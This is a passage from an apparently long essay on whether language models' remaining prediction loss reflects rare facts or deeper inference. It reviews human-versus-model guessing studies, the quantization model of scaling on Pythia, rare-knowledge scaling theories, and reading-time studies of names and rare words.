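Gwern's essay gives the figure of 0.7 without deriving it, and links to a page of entropy estimates. A reader complained that 0.7 did not appear on that page either, and that the estimates there varied so much that GPT-3 might already have beaten people. Gwern replied that the figure was a judgment that started from Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 and a theoretical estimate of 0.8 for the entropy of very long texts. Gwern then rounded the other estimates down, believing that such studies underestimate people because they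 use few genres, give participants little training and include no riddles or complicated chains of cause and effect.

The 0.6 and the 0.8 both refer to the entropy of the text, the loss a perfect predictor would have. Cover and King's best player had a loss of almost double 0.7. The reason for rounding down is also about a different question. People might well beat models on a text full of riddles, but the last-bits claim is about loss on ordinary text, where riddles are rare.

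GPT-3 may already have done slightly better than Gwern's human figure of 0.7 bits per character, since its fitted loss was about 0.62. The comparison is loose because nobody tested people on GPT-3's data.

Recent estimates show how much a model's loss depends on the choice of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B over 925 Reddit stories and got a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 1 bit per character. Their estimates were lower for children's stories and higher for poetry. At four characters per token, the newer Llama model's loss on the Reddit stories was 0.3 bits per character higher than GPT-3's fitted loss on its own mixture of text, though Llama's training for conversation may have raised its figure somewhat. A mismatch between texts could therefore produce most of the 0.4 bits that Gwern attributed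 to missing understanding.

Scheibner and colleagues found that their models were within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. With more context, a growing fraction of tokens became almost certain, which accounted for about half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty. Shannon's players never had thousands of characters of context. The extra certainty could come from inference or from copying, and the averages don't separate the two.

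Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain what the entropy consists of. They had a model divide each story into a few coherent chunks, then keep dividing the chunks until each was a single token or a small group of tokens. A random process that splits texts into up to four parts at each level produced chunks of similar sizes and had an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. They suggest that the way a story branches into events and details accounts for much of its unpredictability. So far the evidence is mainly that the random process's entropy agrees with the entropy they were trying to explain, and the two could agree without measuring the same thing.

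### Sixty players against GPT-3

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of people and models in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Their website showed players a random stretch of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and asked for the single most likely next token. It then revealed the right token and asked for the next one. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. They were staff or advisers of the AI safety group Redwood Research, or paid participants from a Facebook group.

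The players were right 29 percent of the time and GPT-3 56 percent. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. An earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues found a smaller gap on a podcast transcript, where 50 people together got 28 percent and GPT-2 got 36 percent.

Top guesses reveal little about a predictor's other probabilities, so the team ran a second experiment to estimate human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, players saw the opening of a web page and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that GPT-2 small had generated. They rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. Each answer gives the ratio between the player's probabilities for the two tokens. Adding up these ratios over the whole vocabulary,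 with the real token's probability always in the denominator, gives one divided by that probability. The team estimated the sum from a sample of likely tokens.

Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons in this experiment. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is much weaker than the first because the method assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind and can express them accurately, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that human perplexity is high but that they had no good way to measure it precisely.

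They also rejected another popular figure, a human perplexity of 12 per word. It came from a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The researchers plotted those ratings against the perplexities of some early models and extended the curve far beyond the best model.

Peer review weakened some of the claims the team had first made in a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. Players who had never studied how GPT-2 splits text were bad at guessing tokens that were word fragments. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. Roger wrote under the post that the original results were slightly overstated, and no longer thought that people were clearly worse than GPT-2 small, but remained confident that any base model people actually use to generate text would easily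 beat humans.

The result is hard to reconcile with a human score of 0.7 bits per character. This text averages 4.5 characters per token, so that score would mean a perplexity of about 9. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 12.5 on similar text and picked the right token 58 percent of the time. To score 0.7 bits per character, people would need to assign better probabilities than GPT-J while picking the right token half as often.

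It also undermines the idea of a human floor, a level of loss that models could reach only by understanding text as people do. GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people, yet models of about its size predicted as well as people or better. Mahoney therefore can't equate human-level prediction with artificial intelligence, at least for average prediction. The last-bits claim doesn't depend on that equivalence, because inference could still account for much of the loss that remains below the human level. But its defenders can no longer argue that models must lack understanding because their loss is higher than a person's.

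### Time, practice and what the average rewards

Readers of the forum post objected that the contest was unfair. When people call a Go program superhuman, they compare it with players who have trained for years, but most people in this game had practiced for an hour or two at most. The seven who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, got only 26 to 32 percent right. This suggests that a little practice doesn't help much, but it doesn't show what years of practice would do.

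The players also had much less time for each guess than earlier players. Five hours for 500 tokens is 36 seconds per token. Cover and King's players spent about four minutes on each character, or 18 minutes per average-length token, and they had statistical aids that the website did not provide.

One commenter went further and argued that the brain probably predicts language very well, but that people can't access those predictions and state them as percentages. If so, no guessing game would show how good the predictions are. Another replied that the brain may ignore much of what perplexity rewards, because it is of little use in life to know which of several similar wordings a writer will choose. A person could be far better than GPT-3 at grasping what a writer means, but so much worse at guessing the phrasing that they do worse on average.

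This second explanation needs no hidden abilities, and a rough calculation supports it. Working out the murderer in a detective novel lowers a model's total loss by about 3 bits, while predicting the wording better by 0.1 bits per character lowers it by 50,000 bits over the novel's 500,000 characters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) discusses Shlegeris and colleagues' result and similarly argues that a model that beats people on average may still be poor at planning, and may owe its lead to having stored more general knowledge.

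### Which words people find easier

No study has published human and model losses side by side for names, facts and inferences. One obstacle is that human guesses are too coarse. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, used datasets with about 40 to 90 human answers for each blank. If none of 40 people gives the word that came next, its measured probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite, so researchers have to assign it some small probability by hand. GPT-2 can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand word from a one-in-a-million word. Nair and Oh found that GPT-2's probabilities predict reading times better than human guesses do, and that this finer resolution helped explain why, as did GPT-2's greater ability to distinguish between rare words and between words of similar meaning.

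Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' lead to two kinds of memory. Models retain far more facts, names and set phrases than any reader. When a sentence continues with the name of the astronomer Carrington, Llama 3 gives high probabilities to astronomers' names, including the right one. Oh and Linzen contrast this with the guesses of 41 people. Models also have near-perfect access to the preceding text, so when a passage repeats, they predict the repeated words with near certainty, unlike people. The evidence, which Oh and Linzen call preliminary, suggests that models overtook people mostly on recall tokens and copying.

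People may still be better at guessing some words that follow from the meaning of a sentence. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 short sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people. One was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people most often finished with "hive", "swarm" or "bee". The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters gave a probability of only about a quarter to words that three-quarters of people chose. Larger Pythia models ranked the answers more as people did, and relied less on which words commonly occur together. Psychologists wrote these openings for experiments, so there is no original next word to score against. People also tend to guess more common words than writers use, so a model that spreads its probability more widely may predict real text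 better.

The closest thing to a human score on words that need broad context is for LAMBADA, the test on which GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0. OpenAI put human perplexity between 1 and 2 but gave no source. Shlegeris and colleagues think this was an educated guess based on how the test was made. Its makers kept only passages whose last word human readers had guessed correctly, so people score well on it by design.

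## Loss on ten million tokens in the Pythia models

A model's losses on individual tokens might show what the remaining loss consists of, which human scores can't. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded these losses for the Pythia models and proposed a theory of why the average loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly.

The models are now outdated. The largest one tested has 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a year older, is about eleven times as large and trained on nearly five times as much text. The theory is still in use, and it has direct implications for the order in which models learn facts and inference.

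### Skills and facts in order of use

Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction depends on a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the pieces' frequencies of use follow a power law, as word frequencies do, with a few pieces useful constantly and a great many only rarely.

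A piece can be a stored fact or a procedure. One example is completing "2534 + 7261 =", for which the paper cites Gwern's argument about memorizing sums.

Number the pieces from the most used to the least used, and let piece k help with a fraction pₖ of all tokens, where

pₖ = k^−(a+1) / Z

Here a is a positive constant and Z makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version of the theory, each token depends on exactly one piece, and learning a piece saves the same number of bits, s, on every token that depends on it. A model that has learned the first n pieces still pays s extra bits on every token that depends on a later piece. Its reducible loss is therefore

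s × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ (s / aZ) × n^−a

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The total falls as a smooth power of n even though each piece arrives all at once, because any single piece is only a tiny part of the total.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every piece takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to the parameter count N and the reducible loss falls as N^−a. They also assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples of a piece to learn it. A piece that is ten times rarer then takes ten times as much text to learn, and the loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−a/(a+1)), more slowly than with N.

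### Five hundred parity problems

Nobody knows what the pieces are in real text, so the team first built an artificial task in which they are known. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three positions among the task bits, and the network has to answer whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Knowing the three positions for one subtask doesn't help with another.

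The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with a = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears in about a third of the inputs, roughly 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks of 10 to 500 neurons on 10,000 to 5 million examples from this mixture.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the average loss over the subtasks fell smoothly. The same thing happened when the team varied the size of the network or the amount of data, with each subtask having a rough threshold below which networks did not learn it.

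The theory's exponents were less accurate. A subtask that was ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as many training steps. As a result, the loss fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

The task also illustrates what the last bits might contain. Before a network has learned a subtask it can only guess, so its loss on that subtask is 1 bit per example. One can calculate from the frequencies that learning the 10 most common subtasks removes about 74 percent of the loss, and learning the 100 most common removes about 94 percent. The other 400 subtasks, four-fifths of the total, account for the last 6 percent.

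This agrees with half of Gwern's argument. If ability means the number of different things a model can do, a bit saved late adds far more ability than a bit saved early. But the late subtasks are no deeper than the early ones. All 500 require computing the parity of three bits, and networks learn some of them late only because they are rare. The value of the late subtasks also depends on what people want from the model. Long derivations may be rare in web text, but that doesn't make them less useful to someone who needs one.

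### Which tokens make up the loss

Michaud and colleagues then ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train them. These tokens came from a part of the Pile that was left out of training.

The most common loss by far was close to zero, and larger models had a near-zero loss on a larger fraction of tokens. These tokens contributed very little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, depending on the model's size.

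As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 tokens, 500 have a loss of 0.05 bits, 300 have a loss of 2 bits and 200 have a loss of 7 bits. The average is about 2 bits. The easiest half of the tokens contributes just over 1 percent of the total loss, and the hardest fifth contributes 69 percent.

The loss on a token can't fall by more than its current value, so tokens with near-zero loss can barely improve. Any large improvement in the average has to come from tokens the model still predicts poorly. Those could be recall tokens, inference tokens or unguessable ones. Michaud and colleagues sorted tokens by the size of the loss, not by the kind of word, so the distribution alone isn't evidence for either the last-bits claim or the detail view.

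The distribution also differs from the one in the parity task, where each subtask is either solved or unsolved, so losses cluster around two values. The Pythia losses have no second cluster. To see why, the team followed individual tokens across model sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply between one size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. In the team's terms, borrowed from genetics, a monogenic token depends on a single piece, and a polygenic token depends on several, which models acquire at different scales. The murderer's name in a detective story would presumably be polygenic, because predicting it takes some sense of when a name is due, a record of the characters and the ability to compare their alibis.

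Polygenic tokens make the theory hard to refute, because with enough pieces behind each token, any gradual curve can be described as a series of small jumps. Loss on most tokens falls gradually, which fits nostalgebraist's picture of a model improving at everything together at least as well. Michaud and colleagues concede that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between runs. Wang avoided comparing separate models by looking for steps within training.

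### Why a loss of 5 to 10 bits may be irreducible

Even a perfect predictor would have high loss on many tokens, so better models will not necessarily remove that loss. Suppose that in some context one word follows half of the time, and each of 64 other words follows once in 128 times. The perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit when the common word follows and 7 bits when any other word does, for an average of 4 bits. Seven-eighths of that average comes from the 7-bit tokens, and no model could achieve a lower average.

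Peter's surname is one such case, and so is an ordinary choice of wording where the writer could have continued the sentence in many sensible ways. Sorting tokens by surprisal picks out these cases.

Checking whether a larger model does better on the same tokens is of limited help, because even two equally good models make different mistakes. If someone picks the tokens on which one model did worst, the other will do better on them on average. A fair comparison has to choose its tokens without looking at either model's loss. Michaud and colleagues did not try to separate the reducible and irreducible parts of their distribution, so it can't show how much of the loss at 5 to 10 bits a better model could remove.

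### Grouping tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the pieces inside a real model. A token's gradient lists how much the loss on that token would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If two tokens' gradients point in similar directions, the model probably uses some of the same internal mechanisms to predict both. The team calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens, measured the angle between every pair and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups.

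Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. In most, the next token was always the same and was usually predicted for the same reason. A few followed a more abstract rule. In one, the tokens were different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence in its context. The team also applied the method to a small model trained on simple children's stories and found separate groups for "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after an opening phrase about time, the first words of a quotation, and nouns the story had already mentioned.

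These are mostly shallow skills, but the method was unlikely to find deep ones. Because the calculation takes a lot of compute, Michaud and colleagues ran it on the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters. They used only tokens to which that model gave a probability above about 90 percent, and left out many that it could have copied from earlier in the passage. The groups therefore show what the model could already do almost perfectly, and contain almost none of the remaining loss, which is the part in dispute.

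The sizes of the groups provide a rough test of the theory. If frequencies of use follow the power law, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic scales should be a line with a slope of −(a+1). Across the six smallest Pythia models, loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of about −1.08. The team left out the seventh and largest model because it did not fit the trend. They measured a slope of −1.24 between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they considered the two slopes compatible.

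Almost any plausible exponent would have passed this test. On the parity task, where the true slope is −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The predicted slope is also doubtful. In the theory, the exponent a describes how the loss falls towards its floor, but Michaud and colleagues mention no floor in their fit, and they compare their exponent with 0.076, which comes from a formula without one. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.34, comes from a formula with a floor. It would predict a slope of −1.34, which is closer to the measured −1.24 than the predicted −1.08 is.

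To halve its reducible loss, a model would need about 4,000 times as many pieces if a = 0.083, but about eight times as many if a = 0.34.

### A rare fact and a rare inference

In the simplest version of the theory, depth has no effect on when a model learns something. Suppose that knowing the name of a minor river and being able to check an alibi against a train timetable each help with one token in ten million. Each would then come up 30,000 times in 300 billion tokens. If they save the same number of bits and take up the same amount of space, a model would learn both at the same point.

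The last part of the reducible loss would then be a mixture of rare facts and rare inferences, in the proportions found in the text. Gwern's claim about the last bits would be right if most rarely used pieces were deep, and the detail view would be right if most were facts. The theory doesn't determine which is more common, but it gives one reason to favor the detail view. A general method applies to many tokens, while a fact about a small town applies only to text about that town. A model should learn more general skills earlier, so it would learn a good deal of inference before most facts.

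The equal treatment of facts and inferences depends on the assumption that every piece saves the same number of bits and takes up the same space. Michaud and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption in an appendix, where they let rarer pieces save more bits each time and still got something close to a power law. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) went further and let tasks differ in complexity. In its theory, a task consists of features, and a feature's utility is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's contribution to the task. A model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

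Suppose a fact is a single feature worth 1 unit, and an equally common inference needs ten features worth 0.1 units each. Each feature of the inference then has a tenth of the fact's utility. The inference would have to be ten times as common in text as the fact before a model gave them equal priority.

To test the theory in language models, Huang and colleagues trained open OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Experiments with much simpler networks suggested why. A small network learned something from each batch of examples of a rare task, but training on common tasks then overwrote it. A large network had already learned the common tasks well, so they caused only weak updates, and what it learned about the rare task could build up from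 one batch to the next.

In this result, depth has some influence on the order of learning, as Gwern's account requires. Huang and colleagues also argue that a small enough model could never learn some of what a larger one learns, even from unlimited text. But in their theory, something is complex if it requires many features, even if it requires no inference, so a long, irregular list of facts is also complex.

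Skills can also depend on other skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats the pieces as independent contributions and leaves their structure largely unexplored. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that a hierarchy of dependent pieces might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), in its list of alternatives, cites evidence from language models saved at different stages of training, which learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If an inference combines five skills, a model can't learn it before learning the rarest of the five, however often the text requires the inference. Most facts probably have fewer prerequisites, so this dependence would also delay learning to make inferences.

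*Olmo Hybrid* also extends the quantization model. It lets tasks differ in the resources they require and allows for tasks that a given architecture can't express. A model with that architecture couldn't make an inference of that kind at any size.

### Rare knowledge as the source of the scaling curve

The detail view has its clearest mathematical form in a theory by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. In their model of language, each sentence expresses a piece of knowledge in some grammatical form. The grammar has a fixed size, but the stock of knowledge keeps growing as the text gets longer, and most items in it are rare. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that the reducible loss of the best possible learner is at most of the order of

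K/M^(1−r) + G/M

where M is the number of training sentences and K and G are constants for knowledge and grammar. The number r lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when more of the knowledge is rare.

The grammar term shrinks faster. Suppose the two terms start out equal and r is 0.5. After a hundredfold increase in text, the grammar term falls to a hundredth of its starting value and the knowledge term to a tenth, so knowledge makes up 91 percent of the total. After another hundredfold increase, it makes up 99 percent. If real loss behaved like this bound, almost all of the late reducible loss would come from rare knowledge.

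Pan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only the facts about the most common individuals, and larger models gradually added the rarer ones. Small models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even with enough training. When all the individuals were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat until the models reached a critical size and then fell sharply, instead of declining smoothly as the models grew.

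The experiments show that rare facts alone can produce a smooth scaling curve. But they can't show that rare facts are what remains to be learned in real text, because the theory leaves out inference. It models sentences as only grammar and knowledge, so once a model has learned the grammar, only knowledge is left to learn.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) assumes even less, starting from the skewed frequencies of words. If most words are rare, new ones keep appearing as a text gets longer, at a slowly falling rate. The text therefore never stops supplying new information, and a predictor's loss falls as a power law. This derivation also doesn't require the text to contain any reasoning.

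*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies Michaud and colleagues' theory to training on the same text several times. Repetition provides no new rare skills, so the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text. A larger model would gain little on an inference that its training text hardly ever demonstrates.

Other work attributes the curve to context instead of rare items. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* uses two measurements to predict how fast loss falls with more data. One is how much more predictable text becomes with longer context, and the other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The predicted exponents were 0.185 for a set of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agreed with the exponents of models trained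 on those texts, without being adjusted to fit.

In this account, more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back. The Wikipedia measurements imply that doubling the usable distance takes about 3.7 times as much text, and increasing it a hundredfold would take nearly 6,000 times as much. If that rate continued, clues from three hundred pages earlier would be among the last things a model learned to use, as Gwern expected. But the experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and it is still unclear from the paper whether the theory holds for today's much larger models and longer contexts.

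All of these theories reproduce the smooth fall in loss, but this is weaker evidence for them than it seems. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained two-layer models on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points. They chose the connections at random, so the data had no power law and no heavy tail of rare items. The models only had to learn which points were connected. The loss still followed a power law, and across their random-walk experiments the fit was nearly as good as for real language and sometimes better. Smooth scaling can therefore occur without rare facts, long contexts or reasoning, so a good fit to the loss curve can't show which of these makes up the loss that remains in real text.

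## Names and rare words in models of increasing size

A more direct approach is to sort words into classes and see which classes larger models predict better than smaller ones do. Much of this work comes from research on reading, and at first it seems to support the detail view. Psycholinguists compare a model's surprisal with reading times because people read predictable words faster than unexpected ones. If surprisal closely matches reading times, the model's expectations may resemble a reader's.

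### Seventeen models and two groups of readers

Until about 2022, models with lower loss also predicted reading times better. Then the trend reversed, and larger models did worse. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) looked for the words responsible. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Meta OPT families, up to an OPT model with 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a key to see each new word. The other came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Within every family, each increase in model size worsened the fit to both sets of reading times.

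Oh and Schuler labeled every word by its part of speech, whether it belonged to a proper name, and its place in the sentence's structure. They then searched for the group of words on which the errors in predicted reading time grew fastest as the models improved, set that group aside and searched again. Names ranked at the top for all three model families and both sets of readers. Larger models predicted the names much better than smaller ones did, but readers still slowed down at them.

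The gap in surprisal between the smallest and largest model in a family was typically more than 2 bits on nouns and adjectives, which is larger than the gap over all words. On modal verbs such as "would" and "might", the gap was less than 1 bit.

These results show that names are among the words large models predict best relative to readers, but not that names account for most of the fall in loss. The search ranked groups of words by their mismatch with reading times, and people read names slowly for reasons specific to names. Oh and Schuler also excluded the names of fictional characters in the ten stories, which a model could often have copied from earlier in the story. This leaves the group with a larger share of real people and places, where stored knowledge helps most.

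The mismatch with readers may have other causes. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that a model matches reading times best when its predictions most resemble simple counts of two- or three-word sequences. If readers' eyes mostly respond to such local patterns, any further improvement in the model would worsen the fit, whether from better memory or better inference. The trend also isn't universal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes and found that the larger ones fit reading times worse on news reports but better on a detective novel. The useful evidence on the last-bits claim is therefore the models' surprisals, which researchers can compare without data from readers.

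### The rarest fifth of the words

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) proposed a simpler explanation than word class. They added the Pythia models and two more sets of reading times, including one from people reading Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. They divided the words of each text into five groups by how often each word appears in the Pile. On all four texts, the gap in surprisal between small and large models was widest in the rarest fifth. Names and unusual nouns are mostly rare, so frequency can account for much of the earlier result.

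The paper charts these gaps but does not state them in bits, so the figure of 2 bits for nouns and adjectives remains the clearest indication of their size. In the charts, Pythia models of all sizes learned frequent words first and had similar surprisals for the first 1,000 of their 143,000 training steps. The larger models had lower surprisals from step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens.

To find out how larger models predict rare words, Oh and colleagues limited the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of text. Every cut raised the surprisal of rare words, and raised it more for the larger models, so part of their advantage comes from using text further back. But the larger models still predicted rare words better with only nine tokens, or about seven words. Seven words are too few to introduce several characters or their alibis, so that part of the advantage must come mostly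 from knowing which words go together.

Models can have this knowledge without having memorized the test passages. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three small models on about 21 billion tokens of text, chosen so that no stretch of more than 11 tokens matched the reading material. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five sets of texts. They conclude that large models predict names and rare words through complex associations between words, not by reproducing exact sequences. However, the filter doesn't exclude facts, so the training text can omit a particular editorial and still mention the politicians in it hundreds of times.

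### Gain per word and total gain

A study of vocabulary size seems to point the other way. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) mainly studied why models do better with larger vocabularies. They also compared models of different sizes with the same vocabulary, and concluded that adding parameters mostly reduces the loss on the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three-quarters of ordinary web text.

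Multiplying each model's reported total loss by the reported share that falls on frequent words gives its loss on those words. Comparing two models then shows how much of the improvement comes from frequent words. For example, frequent words account for about 70 percent of the loss in both Pythia 1B and Pythia 6.9B, which is 1.76 nats per token in the smaller model and 1.58 in the larger. Frequent words therefore account for 0.18 nats of the total improvement of 0.25.

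| Models compared | Total loss (nats per token) | Frequent words' share of the loss | Frequent words' share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M and 1B | 4.32 and 2.51 | 48% and 70% | about 18% |
| Pythia 1B and 6.9B | 2.51 and 2.26 | 70% and 70% | about 70% |
| OLMo-2 1B and 7B | 2.35 and 2.12 | 71% and 72.5% | about 57% |

The last column is approximate because rounding in the published shares could shift the lower two figures by about ten points. Even so, Chung and Kim's conclusion applies only to the larger models, because more than four-fifths of the improvement between the two smallest models came from words outside the top 2,500.

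The results for larger models are compatible with a special advantage on rare words, because a larger model can save more bits on each rare word and still make most of its total gain on other words. If a class of words makes up a fraction f of the text and a larger model saves an average of g bits on each, the class contributes f × g to the fall in average loss. Suppose 30 words in every 1,000 are names, and a larger model saves 2 bits on each name and 0.2 bits on each other word. It then saves 60 bits on the names and 194 bits on the other words, so names account for less than a quarter of the total even though the saving per word is ten times as large for names.

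The OLMo-2 figures fit this pattern. If frequent words make up three-quarters of the test text, the larger model's loss is lower by about 0.18 nats per frequent token and 0.39 per rarer token. Although the reduction per token is about twice as large for rarer words, frequent words still account for more of the total reduction. For Pythia 1B and 6.9B, the two reductions per token are too close to tell which is larger.

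Different meanings of "rare" explain another apparent conflict. In a separate test, Chung and Kim took the bottom 10,000 words from a list of the 333,333 most common words on the web. From Pythia 1B to 6.9B, the average loss on these words fell by only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.46 on the frequent words. But a word at the bottom of that list appears roughly once in 100 million words. The rarest fifth in Oh and colleagues' 2024 comparison is a fifth of all the words in the text, counting every occurrence, so it must begin not far beyond the 2,500 most common words. Word frequencies are extremely uneven. In one large collection of educational web pages, according to *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), 30 distinct tokens make up a third of the text, another 1,215 the next third, and 49,059 the rest.

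Loss on the hardest tokens may barely improve because nobody could predict them. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models that started training from different parameter values and sorts tokens by the average of the two models' losses. The better model gained most on moderately to highly difficult tokens. The hardest tokens were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols, which neither model could predict. The paper describes the tokens where the better model gained most as demanding "contextual integration and reasoning", which would support the last-bits claim, though some of them may need only copying.

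Chung and Kim's results count against the simplest version of the detail view, in which names and rare facts make up nearly all of what larger models still gain. They are weaker evidence that the gains come from inference. Oh and Linzen point out that models can memorize famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence. Most of its words are common, so a model that has memorized it lowers its loss on frequent words without inference.

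### Four ways to predict a name

A model can predict a name in several ways, although names look like the clearest case for the detail view. Predicting "Presley" after "Elvis" takes only a stored pairing of the two words, and Oh and Schuler use this example to explain why names are so easy for large models. Completing "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" requires the stored fact that the city is Tupelo. If a novel has introduced a character called Truus, a model can copy the name when she appears again. If several characters are in the room, a model may have to infer which one the writer means.

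Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, measured GPT-J's loss on each part of speech as they extended the context from one token to about 1,000. For most parts of speech, the loss stopped improving after 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their loss kept falling, and at 162 tokens they became easier to predict than common nouns.

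A context of 162 tokens is about 120 words. The loss on names kept falling as the context grew, which suggests that names depend heavily on what came earlier in the text. If models predicted names mainly from pairings such as "Elvis Presley", a few words would be enough and the loss would level off early. The test covered only eight documents, about 20,000 tokens, so the exact crossing point could easily differ in other texts. Cífka and Liutkus also found that names in the context helped the larger models more than the smallest one, but they couldn't tell whether the larger models had memorized more names or were better at copying them.

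Other experiments support the copying explanation, at least in books. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) lists the tokens on which a model with an added long-range memory most outperformed one without it. They were mostly names from the same book, such as Truus and Kneirtje in a Dutch play, and nearly all had last appeared more than 512 tokens earlier, too far back for the model to look up directly. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), a model designed for long texts kept getting better at predicting words that had last appeared between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens earlier. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) reports that deleting everything except names and quantities from the distant context removed only about a third of the information the model could use there.

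Newer models probably have little room to improve at the easiest copying. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) breaks down the loss of standard models and of hybrids, which replace some of the standard mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens with a running summary of the text. The hybrids had a lower loss overall, but their advantage shrank when the text repeated an earlier sequence of words and almost disappeared when that sequence was long. Both designs already predict long repeats well. The paper compares architectures, so it doesn't show how much a larger model of either type would improve.

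Copying a name's tokens and inferring which person or thing is meant appear to require different computations. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending* (2026) draws this conclusion from experiments that prevented the other tokens in a passage from taking in information from a name, but let the position that had to produce the name attend to it directly. The model then had trouble reproducing the exact name.

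Many predictions require both copying and reasoning. GPT-3 improved greatly on LAMBADA, a test in which 48 percent of the missing words are proper nouns. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) reports that people could rarely guess a name unless the passage had already mentioned it. Copying narrows the answer to the names in the passage, but if two people are talking, the model also has to work out whose turn it is to speak.

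The detective story shows how this mixture can mislead. Suppose that a small model fails to track the characters and gives the murderer's name a probability of 1/4096, for a loss of 12 bits. A larger model gives each of the eight suspects an equal probability, so its loss is 3 bits. A model that correctly infers the murderer has a loss close to zero. Narrowing the options to the suspects reduces the loss by 9 bits and identifying the murderer reduces it by about 3 more, but a breakdown by word class would record the whole reduction as a gain on names.

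### Why word class is a poor label for reasoning

The same problem affects common words, as the last two of these blanks show.

| Blank | Class of the missing word | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Elvis ___" | Name | A stored pairing |
| "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ___" | Name | A stored fact |
| "The murderer, he said, was ___" | Name | Inference, if the clues settle it |
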